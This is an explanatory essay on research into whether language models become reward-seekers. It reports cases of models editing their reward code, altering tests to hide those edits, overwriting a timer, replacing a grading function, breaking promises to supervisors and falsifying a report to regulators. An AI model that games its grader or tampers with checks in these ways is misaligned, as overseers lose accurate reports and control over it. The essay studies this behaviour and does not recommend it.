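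In his other objection, Branwen uses this distinction against Turner. A model-free algorithm can produce a policy that pursues reward, so considering only model-free algorithms does not rule out reward-seeking policies. In his example, REINFORCE trains a network to choose between two levers. A simple network without any input learns to always pull the left lever, which gives the reward. If someone swaps the levers after training, the network still pulls the left one.

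A network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to respond when two levers swap their chances of giving a reward. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent. Swaps are rare, so before a losing streak the odds of a recent swap are about 1 to 1,000. A loss on the lever that used to be better is four times as likely after a swap, so five losses in a row multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and make a swap about as likely as not. A well-trained network will then change levers, even though REINFORCE is no longer updating its weights.

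This example shows that policy gradients can produce a policy that tracks reward. It is less informative about reward optimisers in Turner's sense, because collecting the reward is the whole task, so the two never conflict. The network also needs access to its past rewards. Language models usually receive no record of their scores, but they can often read the tests or predict what a grader will check.

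### Turner's revision

After reports that language models had cheated, people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay, in which he predicted that trained systems would not primarily try to raise the reward signal for its own sake. In a reply published on 19 December 2025, he argues that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, and reward optimisation. He admits that he had drafted a post conceding some failed predictions before he remembered that the essay was never about specification gaming.

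He did withdraw one argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward-seeking would need to take hold early in training to become a system's main goal, and that a system would not yet know about reward that early. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they can think about it from the first update, and training can strengthen those thoughts. A commenter had raised much the same objection in 2022, arguing that capable policies would think about reward because they would understand machine learning.

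Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then. Besides models' early knowledge of reward, he mentions the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, which a model may learn from its training text and then act out. He also now thinks it is easy to give a language model almost any priority, including reward. A developer could tell a model to maximise its reward, collect its answers, and train it on them with the instruction removed. Removing an instruction in this way taught GPT-4o-mini to cheat.

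He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimiser spontaneously. He set out criteria for deciding whether he is wrong, which require a credible published result about a system that:

- chooses a higher reward signal without the task done over the task done without it, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks;
- learned to do so through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on demonstrations of it;
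- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second, stricter prediction is that such a system would only be imitating what people write about AI. To refute this, researchers would also have to reproduce the result in a model that had read nothing about AI, show that the result persists after they reliably remove stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or credibly trace it to reinforcement learning alone.

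The requirement to influence the reward signal is stricter than Turner's 2022 definition, which mentioned only choices. A system might never interfere with its reward and still make every decision by predicting its grader's verdict. Such a system might not meet the new criteria, but flaws in the grader that training never reached would still be dangerous.

Readers of the reply disagreed about whether the distinction matters in practice. One thought that reward optimisation and specification gaming would look the same unless a system got the chance to overwrite the reward value in a computer's memory. Another answered that the difference changes a designer's priorities, because protecting the reward function matters much more if the system pursues reward. A third placed o3 in between, saying that it wants to "solve the task" by its own idea of what counts as solving it, and that this idea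 is closer to the reward than to what people intended.

### How often models tamper

Turner's main experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. Turner writes that it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, but the paper reports 45 of 32,768. In 7 of those 45, the model also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit, so Turner's figure is closer to the number of concealed cases.

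Either count supports his point that the model nearly always left an obviously vulnerable reward function alone. But a comparison model that had not trained on the earlier exploits never edited its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. Training on those exploits therefore seems to have made tampering at least 40 times as common.

Denison and colleagues did not train the model on the final task, where it tampered in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 14 in 10,000. If the edits raised its reward, further training could make them common, as with the rare exploits discussed earlier. We also can't tell from the experiment why the model made the edits. It may have been pursuing the reward, or it may have applied a habit of altering files that record success.

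Turner describes what people have observed so far as "basically pure specification gaming". The o3 case, in which the model replaced a grading function, fits that description less easily. A commenter raised a similar incident, in which a model told to make a program fast overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. Someone replied with a suggestion to follow the causal chain from the world, through the measurements, to the reward calculation and the stored number. By that test, a timer is an input to the calculation, like the camera in the maze. A grading function is the calculation itself, so replacing it is tampering by the usual definition. But o3 was not in training at the time, so the incident doesn't show whether it cared about reward.

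### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can learn more about motives by changing what a model believes its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with OpenAI models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Simply telling the model about the grader is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it decided that the conflict between user and grader was a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

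The researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, because a model might simply copy any descriptions of AI behaviour. They included a party that disagreed with the grader because a model that had read only about the grader might conclude that its developers wanted the same thing, and follow the grader to serve them.

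In the main test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use an editing tool it needs to complete its coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3, both saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
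|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed that rate a great deal. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, also showed a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

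To check that the effect was specific to graders, the researchers repeated the experiment with coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four saved versions of o3. The documents set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another in pairs. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader grew during o3's training, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

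The method seems somewhat biased towards the grader. When Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, three of the four main tests still showed a slight preference for the grader. They think the training was too weak to overcome the model's existing preferences. A change between two versions of the same model is therefore better evidence than a single score. For example, after Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed coding tasks, the model's shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less.

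This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants, but it does not show that the model meets Turner's criteria for a reward optimiser. Breaking its promise let the model both finish the coding task and please the grader, so it never chose reward over the task. It also did not try to alter the reward signal. The method cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified, because both would act on the same beliefs about the grader.

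### Reasoning about graders

Models also write about their graders without any special training. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in about 30 per cent of transcripts and took an action aimed at one in about 40 per cent, so some of these actions occurred without such reasoning. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 identified the conflict and answered 4. This is close to choosing the reward without doing the task, but Højmark and colleagues selected the transcript to illustrate the behaviour, and the model might have treated the description of the grader as another instruction.

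*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple setting for studying such conflicts. Its designers could tell the model that it was in a test of reward hacking, that exploiting the test would be misaligned, or that they did not want it to do so. They warn that the results are hard to interpret because they partly measure how a model prefers to read an ambiguous situation. A commenter noticed that the released version of o3 scored lower than its two training versions and suggested that later safety training might be why.

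In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study the broader habit of reasoning about oversight outside the scenario a model has been given. A model can reason this way and still ignore what its overseers want, or guess wrongly about it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test but concludes that it should follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones it is expected to refuse. By the end of o3's capabilities training, its reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in training.

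Turner lists several things a model might mean when it writes that an action will bring higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating the way AI systems talk in its training text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses an automated judge to measure some of these differences. The model receives a request from a user who claims to be one of its graders. The judge records separately whether the model's reasoning mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or shows suspicion of a test. A stated reason is better evidence of motive than a mention, but the model may still want the grader's approval for a further purpose.

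The same caution applies to METR's finding in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. An agent that wants a high score would want to know this, and so would one trying to find out what its task requires.

A model can cheat without seeking reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from "task gaming", in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but misses its purpose. It speculates that training a model to be eager to satisfy people could be enough to increase task gaming, even if none of the training tasks could be gamed. Even models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning may have only a mild tendency to do so. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that sought success or reward only where it was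 fairly easy to get.

Studies of a model's internal activity avoid some of the problems with stated reasons. Anthropic monitored this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 during training and detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to graders, and the model's training reward fell. The patterns therefore influenced its behaviour, but Anthropic found that suppressing them mostly changed habits of style and presentation. Most of the time, the model seemed to expect a grade without acting on that expectation, although in some cases it appeared to try deliberately to satisfy the grader.
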